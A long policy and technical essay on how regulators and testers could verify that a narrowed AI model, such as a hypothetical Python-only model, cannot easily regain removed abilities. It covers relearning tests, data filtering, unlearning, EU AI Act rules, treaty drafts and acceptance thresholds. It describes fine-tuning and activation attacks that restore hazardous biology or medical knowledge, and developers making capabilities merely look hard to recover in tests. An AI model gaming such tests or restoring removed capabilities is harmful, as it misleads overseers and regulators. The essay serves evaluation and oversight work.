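Filtering did less well against some other attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' activations directly, scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without options. They suspect the attack led the models to use tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The filtered models could also still use hazardous biology information supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

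As a further defence, they trained models on versions of the hazardous papers rewritten with false information. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the text still made them more familiar with the subject.

Even the main result is a limited measure of how hard recovery is, because the fine-tuning, though long, used one learning rate and mostly one kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably work better, and that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, and note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Getting data would be little obstacle to someone who wanted to add ordinary chemistry to the Python model, because textbooks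 are easy to find.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford compared filters that work on whole documents with filters that work on single tokens. The difference matters because medical text also appears in documents about other subjects. About 77% of the documents in their training data contained at least one medical token. Their document filter flagged only 18% of documents, so it missed a lot of medical text. It also removed a lot of harmless text, because only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

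Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filter. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model, using the learning rate that reached that level fastest. The table gives results for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

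| How the model lost medicine | Fine-tuning tokens needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token masking | 3 times |
| Token removal | 13 times |

The factor of 13 lies within the range of 5 to 20 that Marosi and Antal measured between chess models that were never taught a skill and those that had lost it. Ranking the models by their initial scores would have given the opposite order. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model's error on medical text was about three times that of the token-removal model, but the RMU model's error fell steeply within a couple of steps.

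Document filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues than for Rathi and Radford. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set their filter to remove too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed medical text against lost harmless text. Medicine is also a broader subject than weapons biology, so more of it probably gets past a filter. The studies also differ in model size and in what counts as recovery, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

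Both studies removed one subject and kept everything else. Another of Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments suggests that filtering down to a single permitted task is harder. They trained 40 networks on four single-switch tasks and the task combining all four switches, and 27 learned the combination within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone did. Apparently a network has to learn the simple tasks before it can learn the combination. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad range of text. Still, if learning Python is similar to learning the combination, a developer who wants a model that only writes Python would have to train it broadly first and remove the other abilities afterwards.

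### Why a larger filtered model can have a wider gap but be easier to restore

Rathi and Radford report that filtering became more effective as models grew. They measure this by compute slowdown, which is the computation the filtered model used divided by the computation an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

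The slowdown grows because filtered models improve more slowly at medicine as computation increases. If *C* is the computation used for training, the errors on medical text roughly follow

- unfiltered model: error = *A* × *C*^(−*p*)
- filtered model: error = *B* × *C*^(−*q*), with *q* smaller than *p*

Setting the two errors equal and solving for the unfiltered model's computation shows that the slowdown grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *q*/*p*). If *q* were half of *p*, a hundred times more computation would make the slowdown ten times as large.

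The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how far behind the model is before anyone fine-tunes it. It does not mean that restoring medical capability takes 7,000 times as much work as anything else. The fine-tuning results follow the opposite trend, with Rathi and Radford needing a smaller share of the pretraining computation to bring a larger model level with an unfiltered one.

Both trends can hold at once because a larger model learns more about everything in its training data. As models grow, the unfiltered model gets better at medicine, so the filtered one falls further behind. The filtered model also gets better at everything else, and Marosi and Antal argue that this leaves it less to learn when someone gives it medical papers.

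A smaller share is not necessarily a smaller amount. The figures below are invented, with 20 tokens of pretraining for each parameter.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 60 million | 1.8 billion |
| Pretraining | 1.2 billion tokens | 36 billion tokens |
| Share of pretraining needed to restore medicine | 10% | 1% |
| Medical text needed | 120 million tokens | 360 million tokens |
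| Computation needed | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

Restoring the medical capability takes a tenth of the previous share of the computation used to build the model. In absolute terms, though, the attacker needs three times as much text and 90 times as much computation.

The share fell faster for RMU than for any of the filters, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size. It may not keep growing, because Rathi and Radford's largest model was small by commercial standards, and they warn that much more capable models might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

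### What to ask about the training history

Testers benefit most from knowing what weights the final model started training from. If those weights came from a general model, residual capability is a serious possibility, whether the developer calls the method pruning, unlearning or distillation. If the developer used a method like UNDO, the tester should ask how much of the original weights remained, which is set by α in UNDO.

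If the developer filtered the training data, the tester should ask when the filtering began, because a developer who filtered only the final stage could truthfully say that it trained the model on filtered data. Rathi and Radford found that, in models with up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

The tester needs the filter's written definition of the subject as well as evidence of how much the filter missed. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, so their models could still learn from text on all three. They mention that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. For the Python model, the tester could search for chemistry packages in the data that passed the filter, since their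 comments and documentation may explain a good deal of chemistry.

Developers usually retrain a pruned model to repair it, and may fine-tune any narrowed model on general instructions before selling it. Either step could restore the model's knowledge of chemistry after the developer had tested for it and found none. The tester should ask for a list of everything the model was trained on between narrowing and release, and run the tests on the final version.

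It is also worth asking which other versions the developer saved, since these might supply the positive control and the never-taught reference model.

The tester can check some of the developer's account by training the model further. If the Python model started from random weights and trained on well-filtered data, more training on ordinary Python should not improve its chemistry, just as training on Wikipedia articles did not improve O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on the filtered subject. The Python model also should not learn chemistry faster than the never-taught reference model. If either happens, the filter missed a lot of chemistry or the developer's account is wrong.

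## What do laws and treaty proposals require of a narrowness claim?

A developer can currently call a model narrow without showing how hard it would be to restore the capabilities it lacks. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, the European Commission's criteria for applying it, and the exemptions in two draft treaties on AI do not require a relearning test or a probe. The Commission and the treaties' drafters rely mainly on how much computation was used in training and what the model is for, but a regulator cannot tell from either what capabilities remain in a narrowed model's weights.

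### The EU's definition

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many kinds of downstream system. This applies however the developer puts the model on the market, so selling the Python model as a coding tool would not be enough to make it narrow. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

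The classification matters because providers of general-purpose models have extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its summary page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

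The definition of a general-purpose model sets no measurable threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that listing the abilities such a model must have isn't feasible, and offer an indicative criterion instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but one that providers can estimate fairly easily.

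Suppose the general model behind the Python model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training would have taken

6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

which is six times the threshold. The Python model also generates language in the Commission's sense, because the Commission counts code as text. If the computation spent on the general model counts towards the narrowed one, the criterion points to the Python model being general-purpose, and the developer would need an exception.

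The Commission does not count a model that meets the criterion as general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text and is well over the threshold, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it can do competently. Other examples are models that turn text into speech, generate music or sharpen images. Models that only play chess or forecast weather don't meet the criterion in the first place, because they can't generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission also excludes a sound-effects model that can produce speech, but not speech that stays consistent over a brief conversation. A developer therefore would not have to remove all ability outside the model's intended task.

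A developer would use this exception to make a narrowness claim under EU law, but its examples are a poor guide to narrowed models. In every example that meets the computation threshold, the developer trained the model specifically for its task rather than cutting down a general model. The criterion and its exceptions also don't mention abilities that fine-tuning could bring back. On a literal reading, the Python model could qualify even if 2 million tokens of chemistry text restored its original score. A court might instead decide that a model "is capable of" whatever anyone can easily get it to do, in which case the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore an ability would be relevant.

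A developer who had narrowed one of the largest models could also contest its classification as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market, and it requires their providers to do further work, including adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider whose model passes that threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. This is a formal way to claim that a model can do less than its training suggests. But success would only show that the model isn't among the most capable, which is a much weaker claim than that it is narrow.

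### How firm are these rules?

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines while still assessing each case individually. It may also consider benchmarks in future, and a framework like that of Burden and colleagues could then inform its assessments.

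The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 18 July 2025. The Italian legal website BioDiritto's entry, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), lists them as enacted in November 2025, but the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), shows only the July date. The threshold and examples above come from the July text, so a developer should check them against the adopted version before relying on them.

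The EU has since amended the Act itself through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026. Its first 31 recitals, which explain the reasons for the changes, cover new definitions of a "safety component" and of small and medium-sized companies, and changes to which AI systems the Commission's AI Office supervises. They mention no change to the definition of a general-purpose model. An independent online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and rolled back nothing already in force. The definition therefore probably stands, although any change to it would be made in the articles rather than the recitals.

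### When does a modified model count as new?

The European Commission considers a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model to be the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A third of the lower threshold would be enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens.

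The one-third rule can look like a ready-made recovery budget, but it allows far more fine-tuning than researchers have used in recovery tests:

| Fine-tuning | Tokens | Share of the original training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models | 305 million | 0.055% |
| Marosi and Antal's restoration of Rust programming | 500 million | about 13% |
| One-third rule, for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 33% |

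The one-third threshold is about 600 times the share that O'Brien and colleagues used. Marosi and Antal's share is much closer to it, mainly because they had trained their model on fewer than 4 billion tokens. Their 500 million tokens of fine-tuning would be only 0.003% for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Yet that fine-tuning closed most of the gap in working Rust code between the filtered model and an unfiltered one. Both shares are below a third, so by this measure neither experiment would have made the researchers providers of a new model.

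The European Commission wrote the rule to decide who must provide documentation. It reasons that a modification using more than a third of the original model's training compute probably changes the model enough to matter to authorities and companies that build on it, and uses enough data to raise copyright questions. The Commission's FAQ says the high threshold keeps most fine-tuning outside the rule. Even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only the modification. A recovery test, by contrast, looks for the smallest amount of training that brings an ability back.

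The Commission expects a significant change above a third, but a developer would be wrong to cite the rule as evidence that fine-tuning below a third can't change a model significantly. For example, Che and colleagues restored much of their models' hazardous biology knowledge in at most 16 steps of fine-tuning.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, and it wanted to treat models of all sizes equally. This works for models that differ in their number of parameters, but not for models that differ in how much data they were originally trained on. If two models each have 7 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens reaches the threshold after 333 billion more, and one trained on 15 trillion reaches it after 5 trillion more. Nothing suggests that restoring chemistry to the second model would take 15 times as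 much text.

The rule also covers only people who modify a general-purpose model and aren't acting for its original provider, so it doesn't address a developer who narrows its own model. If the Commission accepted that the Python model was not general-purpose, the rule would not clearly apply to someone who later restored its other abilities. The Commission would have to apply the definition again to decide whether the restored model had become general-purpose.

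In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study from a Joint Research Centre collection, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to decide when a modified model is a new one. Testers can measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' ability profiles or answers to individual questions, or they can estimate it from how much computation and data the modification used.

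Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that a profile doesn't show. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 chemistry questions correctly have the same score, but they might have as few as 20 correct answers in common.

The two approaches could easily give different results for a narrowed model. Unlearning can lower a chemistry score from 60% to 25% with very little computation, so the Python model would look new if judged by its behaviour and almost unchanged if judged by the computation used to modify it. Behaviour better measures what a customer would notice, but it can't show residual capability, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean demonstrated.

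Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that setting a threshold is hard for either approach, and call for experiments on how measures of effort relate to changes in behaviour. Relearning curves provide this kind of evidence. They suggest that the amount of computation alone is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, because the same fine-tuning can restore an ability in one model and have almost no effect on another.

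### The treaty drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task), has drafted treaty text for such a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Another draft, *Article IV*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same computation limits.

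Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, which includes fine-tuning, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and could carry out smaller ones without oversight.

Exemptions, which the drafters call carve-outs, could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between the two limits. Both drafts list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. The drafts differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

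| | Scher and colleagues | *Article IV* |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves runs between the limits | US and Chinese inspectors, in writing | An international agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it extends the period |
| Who grants carve-outs | A technical body, subject to a veto by any member of the Executive Council | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council |
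| Standard for a carve-out | The Director-General considers the activity safe | The Director-General considers the activity safe |

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block a carve-out.

Neither draft sets a test of narrowness for these exemptions. Scher and colleagues say they are for "safe, narrow AI activities" but do not define "narrow". The exemption also applies to an activity rather than a model. A company might train a general model that understands language and images, narrow it to driving, and apply under "self-driving vehicles". The Director-General would have to decide whether this was safe, with no instruction to check what else the model could do.

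The evidence that both drafts require is about the training run. For runs between the two limits, the developer must hand over all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give officials supervised access to all the data. On request, it must also provide saved versions of the model, including the final one. Officials can also ask for any further documentation about the run. A tester would need much the same material to run a relearning test, so officials could test a narrowness claim, but neither draft requires them to.

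Scher and colleagues explain that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A relearning test can't help with a decision made before training because it needs a finished model. Their draft does provide for evaluating models trained between the two limits, which would inform the technical body about trends and help it adjust the limits.

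The limits could also leave a gap after training. Suppose a company uses a carve-out to train a driving model with 70 billion parameters, and the weights leak. Anyone could then fine-tune it on up to 24 billion tokens before reaching the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. In the invented comparison of reference models, a general model that had never been taught chemistry needed only 20 million tokens to learn it. Scher and colleagues regard models trained with around 10²² FLOP as harmless so far, which is a reasonable basis for exempting small runs that start from scratch, but a weaker one for exempting those that start from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

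### The case against testing the model alone

Wang and colleagues object to regulating general-purpose AI by testing the model in isolation. They argue that the harm a model does depends on who uses it, for what, and with which checks, so a test that omits these factors can't reveal concrete harms. They borrow the term "framing trap" for the mistake of leaving them out. Their example is S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could reasonably cause or enable critical harm. They argue that this assessment could misjudge where harm arises because it ignores how people and organisations would use the model.

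The objection also applies to narrow models. The Python model might be harmless in a classroom but dangerous in a hospital that runs its code without review. That danger comes from the model's permitted task, so removing all its knowledge of chemistry would not reduce it. A regulator who accepted a narrowness claim would still have to examine how people used the model.

But a narrowness claim is about the model, so checking it requires testing the model. Looking at intended uses also helps less when anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't know or control what people will do with them. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions: rules about uses would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. A test for hidden knowledge of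 biological weapons could plausibly meet these conditions, but a narrowness claim also covers the ability to draft contracts, and a test for that probably would not meet them.

They also warn that technical rules encourage people to design around them. EU law on genetically modified crops targets those made with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar commercial traits. If regulators started accepting a model as narrow because its general capability was hard to recover, developers would have a similar incentive to make that capability look harder to recover in tests without removing it, for example by rescaling the weights as Rosati and colleagues did.

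## What results would justify a regulator in accepting the claim?

A regulator that accepts a false claim that a model is narrow exempts a general model from rules written for general models, while one that rejects a true claim imposes those rules, or even a ban, on a product that didn't need them. No test rules out both mistakes, so the regulator has to decide how high the chance of a false claim must be before accepting it does more harm than good.

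### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 90% of the models that developers submit as narrow have kept some important outside ability. The test wrongly passes 20% of these, and it passes 95% of the models that really are narrow. Out of 1,000 submissions, 900 have kept the ability and 180 of them pass, while 100 are narrow and 95 of them pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes still has the ability is

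180 / (180 + 95) = 65%

The pass has lowered the probability from 90% to 65%, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

Whether the regulator should accept depends on the costs. Let *H* be the harm of accepting a false claim, *C* the cost of rejecting a true one, and *p* the probability that the claim is false. Accepting has an expected cost of *pH* and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so accepting is better when

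*p* < *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If accepting a false claim would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the regulator should accept the claim only when the probability that it is false is below 10%. If that probability is 65%, accepting makes sense only if rejecting a true claim would do almost twice as much harm as accepting a false one.

A regulator needs evidence to estimate *H* and *C*, and has to make a value judgement to compare them. *C* is fairly small if rejecting the claim means more paperwork, as it mostly would in the EU, and large if it means a ban. *H* is much larger for help with biological weapons than for help with drafting contracts, so a regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence about some abilities than others.

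Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) made this kind of calculation for drug trials in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* Regulators conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, the threshold that minimised expected harm was 27.9%. For less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer, it was below 2.5%.

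The 90% in the example is a guess, and a model's training history should change it. If the developer started from random weights and filtered the data well, the regulator might start at 50%, and the same pass would lower the probability to 17%. But a developer's report of filtering isn't enough alone. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

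Further tests also help, if their errors are independent. The table starts again from 90%.

| Tests passed | Chance that the ability remains | Narrow models wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 10% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |

In practice, the tests' errors won't be fully independent. If two teams both retrain a model on exam questions, but its general capability returns only when it is trained on textbooks, the model will wrongly pass both tests.

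The regulator also has to know how often the test wrongly passes a model, which testers can estimate from positive controls. If they restore the hidden ability in all 20 controls, the 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate is 14%. To bring the 90% down to 10% with a single test, the rate would have to be no higher than 1.2%, and showing that takes about 250 controls without a miss. Collections of that size are feasible, since *OpenUnlearning* (2025) used roughly 400 models to check how reliable 12 measures of unlearning were. But controls can only represent the ways of hiding an ability that testers already know about.

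### Four possible standards

The regulator also has to say what counts as a pass. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves the policy's aim. There are at least four plausible rules for a narrowness claim:

- recovery must cost at least a fixed minimum
- the narrowed model must learn no faster than a reference model
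- recovery must cost no less than getting the ability elsewhere
- no probe may score above its control

The table applies the relearning rules to four versions of the Python model. As in the earlier invented example, a general model that was never taught chemistry needs 20 million tokens to reach 60%, and a model trained only on Python needs 500 million. The fixed minimum here is 100 million tokens.

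| Tokens needed to restore chemistry | Fixed minimum | No faster than the never-taught general model | No faster than the Python-only model | No cheaper than elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 20 million | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 200 million | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 500 million | pass | pass | pass | pass |

A fixed minimum is the simplest rule to state and enforce. It needs no reference model and is set in terms of what an attacker would have to spend. But no number is obviously right, and even careful removal may fall far short of the minimum.

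In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters on web text with medical documents filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, which would take one GPU less than two seconds under the earlier assumptions. They also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by reversing the training objective on some of the removed documents once every 50 steps. This raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, or about half a minute on one GPU.

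A regulator who required relearning to take at least 100 million tokens would reject both models. The ability to predict medical text is probably easier to restore than the ability to give good medical advice, so a test of useful ability might show that relearning takes more tokens. Still, a regulator who sets a high minimum should expect to reject some models whose developers removed nearly everything they could. Rejecting those models is defensible if the claim is that nobody can add the ability with little training, but unfair if the claim is only that the weights don't contain it.

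Comparing the narrowed model with a reference model deals with that unfairness, because it separates what the narrowed model kept from what any broadly trained model could learn quickly. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should judge all claims of unlearning this way. If retraining a model without the removed data is too expensive, it recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute and stating what it is.

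A model can pass and still be very easy to extend. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model would be a natural reference for medicine, and it needed under two seconds of training. Their suppression method also shows that a developer can slow a model's learning well below the reference's speed. If a model kept knowledge that let it learn ten times faster than the reference, and suppression slowed its learning twentyfold, it would learn at half the reference's speed and pass.

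The tester must also show that the narrowed model relearns no faster than the reference. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because with three noisy runs of each model, even a large difference might not be statistically significant. It is better to set a margin in advance. For example, the regulator could require 95% confidence that the narrowed model needs at least half as many tokens as the reference.

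The case for comparing the cost of restoring an ability with the cost of getting it elsewhere is that restoring it adds little danger if people can already get it for free. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning to inform OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to do better on biology tasks with a web browser, then compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

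The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model at biology, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so the comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added.

This is a reasonable way to estimate harm but a poor test of narrowness. Anyone can download a general model that knows chemistry, so all four versions of the Python model pass, and so would the original model before narrowing. The result also depends on the date, because a tester repeating the gpt-oss comparison now would have to include newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3.

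The rule can also loosen over time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. The researchers warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If a regulator let each new model make an ability 10% cheaper to get than the cheapest existing route, the cost after ten such releases would be 35% of what it was.

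A rule based on probes would take the fewest resources to apply, and it is the only one of the four that tests for knowledge in the weights without retraining the model. But probes can miss knowledge, so a regulator shouldn't accept a claim just because they found nothing. Probes can also detect knowledge too slight to be useful, so a regulator should treat a result above the control as a reason to run more relearning tests in that subject.

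The other rules help with different parts of the decision. Comparison with the reference model tests what capability remains in the weights, the fixed minimum tests whether recovering that capability takes few resources, and the resources needed to obtain it elsewhere help to estimate *H*.

### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

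*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes the argument formally. It defines a tester by the inputs the tester can tell apart. A model that can make all the same distinctions and some finer ones can answer as though it couldn't make the finer ones, and its answers won't reveal the difference. No test of behaviour alone can therefore detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model. Probes have a similar limit, because a probe that gives the same reading for two internal states can't show which one is present.

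Mahran's proof assumes that a model can produce any pattern of answers that its distinctions allow, which real models may not be able to do. The proof also covers only tests of a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in his terms creates a different model, so the proof doesn't apply to relearning tests. Relearning tests still can't prove that a capability is absent, because an untried training method might recover it.

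Tests can't prove that an ability is absent, and they can only set an upper limit on how much training is needed to restore it. If a tester restores a model's chemistry ability with 2 million tokens, the amount needed is at most 2 million. If every attempt with 500 million tokens fails, this shows only that the methods tried aren't enough with that many tokens. The developer claims that restoring the ability takes a lot of training, so the claim always depends on how good the search for a working method was.

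Regulators in other fields accept claims of absence on similar terms. EU rules once let a country be called free of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that absolute proof of freedom from the disease is impossible, and that the rules now refer to "negligible risk" instead.

Animal health experts start by choosing a design prevalence, the level of infection their testing should be able to detect. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* gives the example of a 10% design prevalence. If at least 10% of the animals are infected, the testing has more than a 95% chance of finding a case. But if it finds none, up to 10% could still be infected.

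The chosen level can decide the outcome, so someone who sets it after seeing the data could pick the result they want. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* used 22 years of monitoring to examine whether the koalas on one island were free of a bacterial infection. Assuming a 7% chance each year that the infection would arrive, the probability that they were free of it was 96.1% when the chosen level, called the design prevalence, was 2%, but 84.8% when it was 1%.

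### Statistical certification

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose an AI certification method that prevents this. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. They call this a normative decision, like setting a speed limit, that engineers can't settle. Then a tester samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

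The method suits the panel of outside tasks, where "failure" means that the narrowed model succeeds at something it shouldn't be able to do. It also lets everyone calculate in advance how many tasks the test needs. Levy and Perl do this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The inequality works for many kinds of score but requires more tasks than necessary when successes are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time would take about 15,000 tasks with no successes using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with about 300 using the exact calculation for independent tasks.

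Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's emergency braking system, but they haven't yet certified a real one. The method covers only failures caused by ordinary variation in the inputs, not deliberate attacks, so it can't be a complete test of relearning. If 1% of fine-tuning methods restore a model's chemistry ability, most methods in a random sample will fail, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it every time.

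### How access changes the requirements

The harm of wrongly accepting a claim depends heavily on how the developer will offer the model, which can range from use inside the company to weights that anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that releasing weights is irreversible, since users can copy, modify and redistribute them beyond the developer's control.

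If customers can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the main evidence should come from testing it with tasks outside its intended domain, jailbreaks, and prompts that supply textbook material. The developer can also watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Someone might still steal the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal them from leading companies.

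Suppose the cost of rejecting a true claim is 1 unit. Accepting a false one costs 1 unit if customers can only send prompts, 10 if they can also fine-tune the model, and 100 once anyone can download the weights. With a 5% chance of theft, the expected harm for the prompt-only model is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 6

and most of that comes from theft. The table puts these invented figures into the rule for acceptance.

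| Access | Expected harm of accepting a false claim | Accept if the chance that the claim is false is below |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only, no risk of theft | 1 | 50% |
| Prompts only, 5% chance of theft | 6 | 14% |
| Customer fine-tuning, 5% chance of theft | 14.5 | 6% |
| Released weights | 100 | 1% |

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit the amount of training, screen the data and test each customer's model before making it available. The tester should try to restore abilities within those limits, including by spreading the training over several jobs or accounts. If customers can fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, they can get around a limit on each job unless the developer also limits the total. The tester should then repeat the work without any limits, to see what someone who stole the model could do.

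For released weights, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend judging a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese AI developer Z.AI. It distinguishes four kinds of user:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools
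- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain all of a model's weights
- well-resourced groups, with money, data and expertise comparable to a developer's

Protecting a model only against the groups most likely to misuse it isn't enough. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. They list other techniques that testers should try, including editing the weights, merging the model with another, and storing it at lower precision.

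Evaluators also lose an advantage when developers release a model's weights. Evaluators can normally use methods that outsiders can't, such as fine-tuning, so their failure to find an ability is somewhat reassuring. Once the weights are public, attackers can use the same methods, as well as ones invented later, and they have more time.

Tse and colleagues suggest staged release as an alternative to a simple yes or no. The developer of GLM-5.3 first gave access to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A regulator could similarly accept the Python model first for use through prompts, then for customer fine-tuning, and decide about releasing the weights only after more teams had tried to restore its abilities.

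### A protocol for the Python model

Suppose the developer wants to offer the Python model and let customers fine-tune it. The numbers in this protocol are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them.

1. The regulator publishes the claim, the form of access and every threshold before testing starts. It also decides which related skills, such as arithmetic and reading English, count as part of writing Python.
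2. The developer gives an independent tester the final weights, the training history and the original general model. The tester checks that these are the weights the developer will use in its service.
3. The tester gives the model 1,000 free-response tasks in each of ten outside fields, including chemistry, medicine and law. One of the ten is a random sample from a wide list of occupations.
4. The tester runs probes in every field, with controls.
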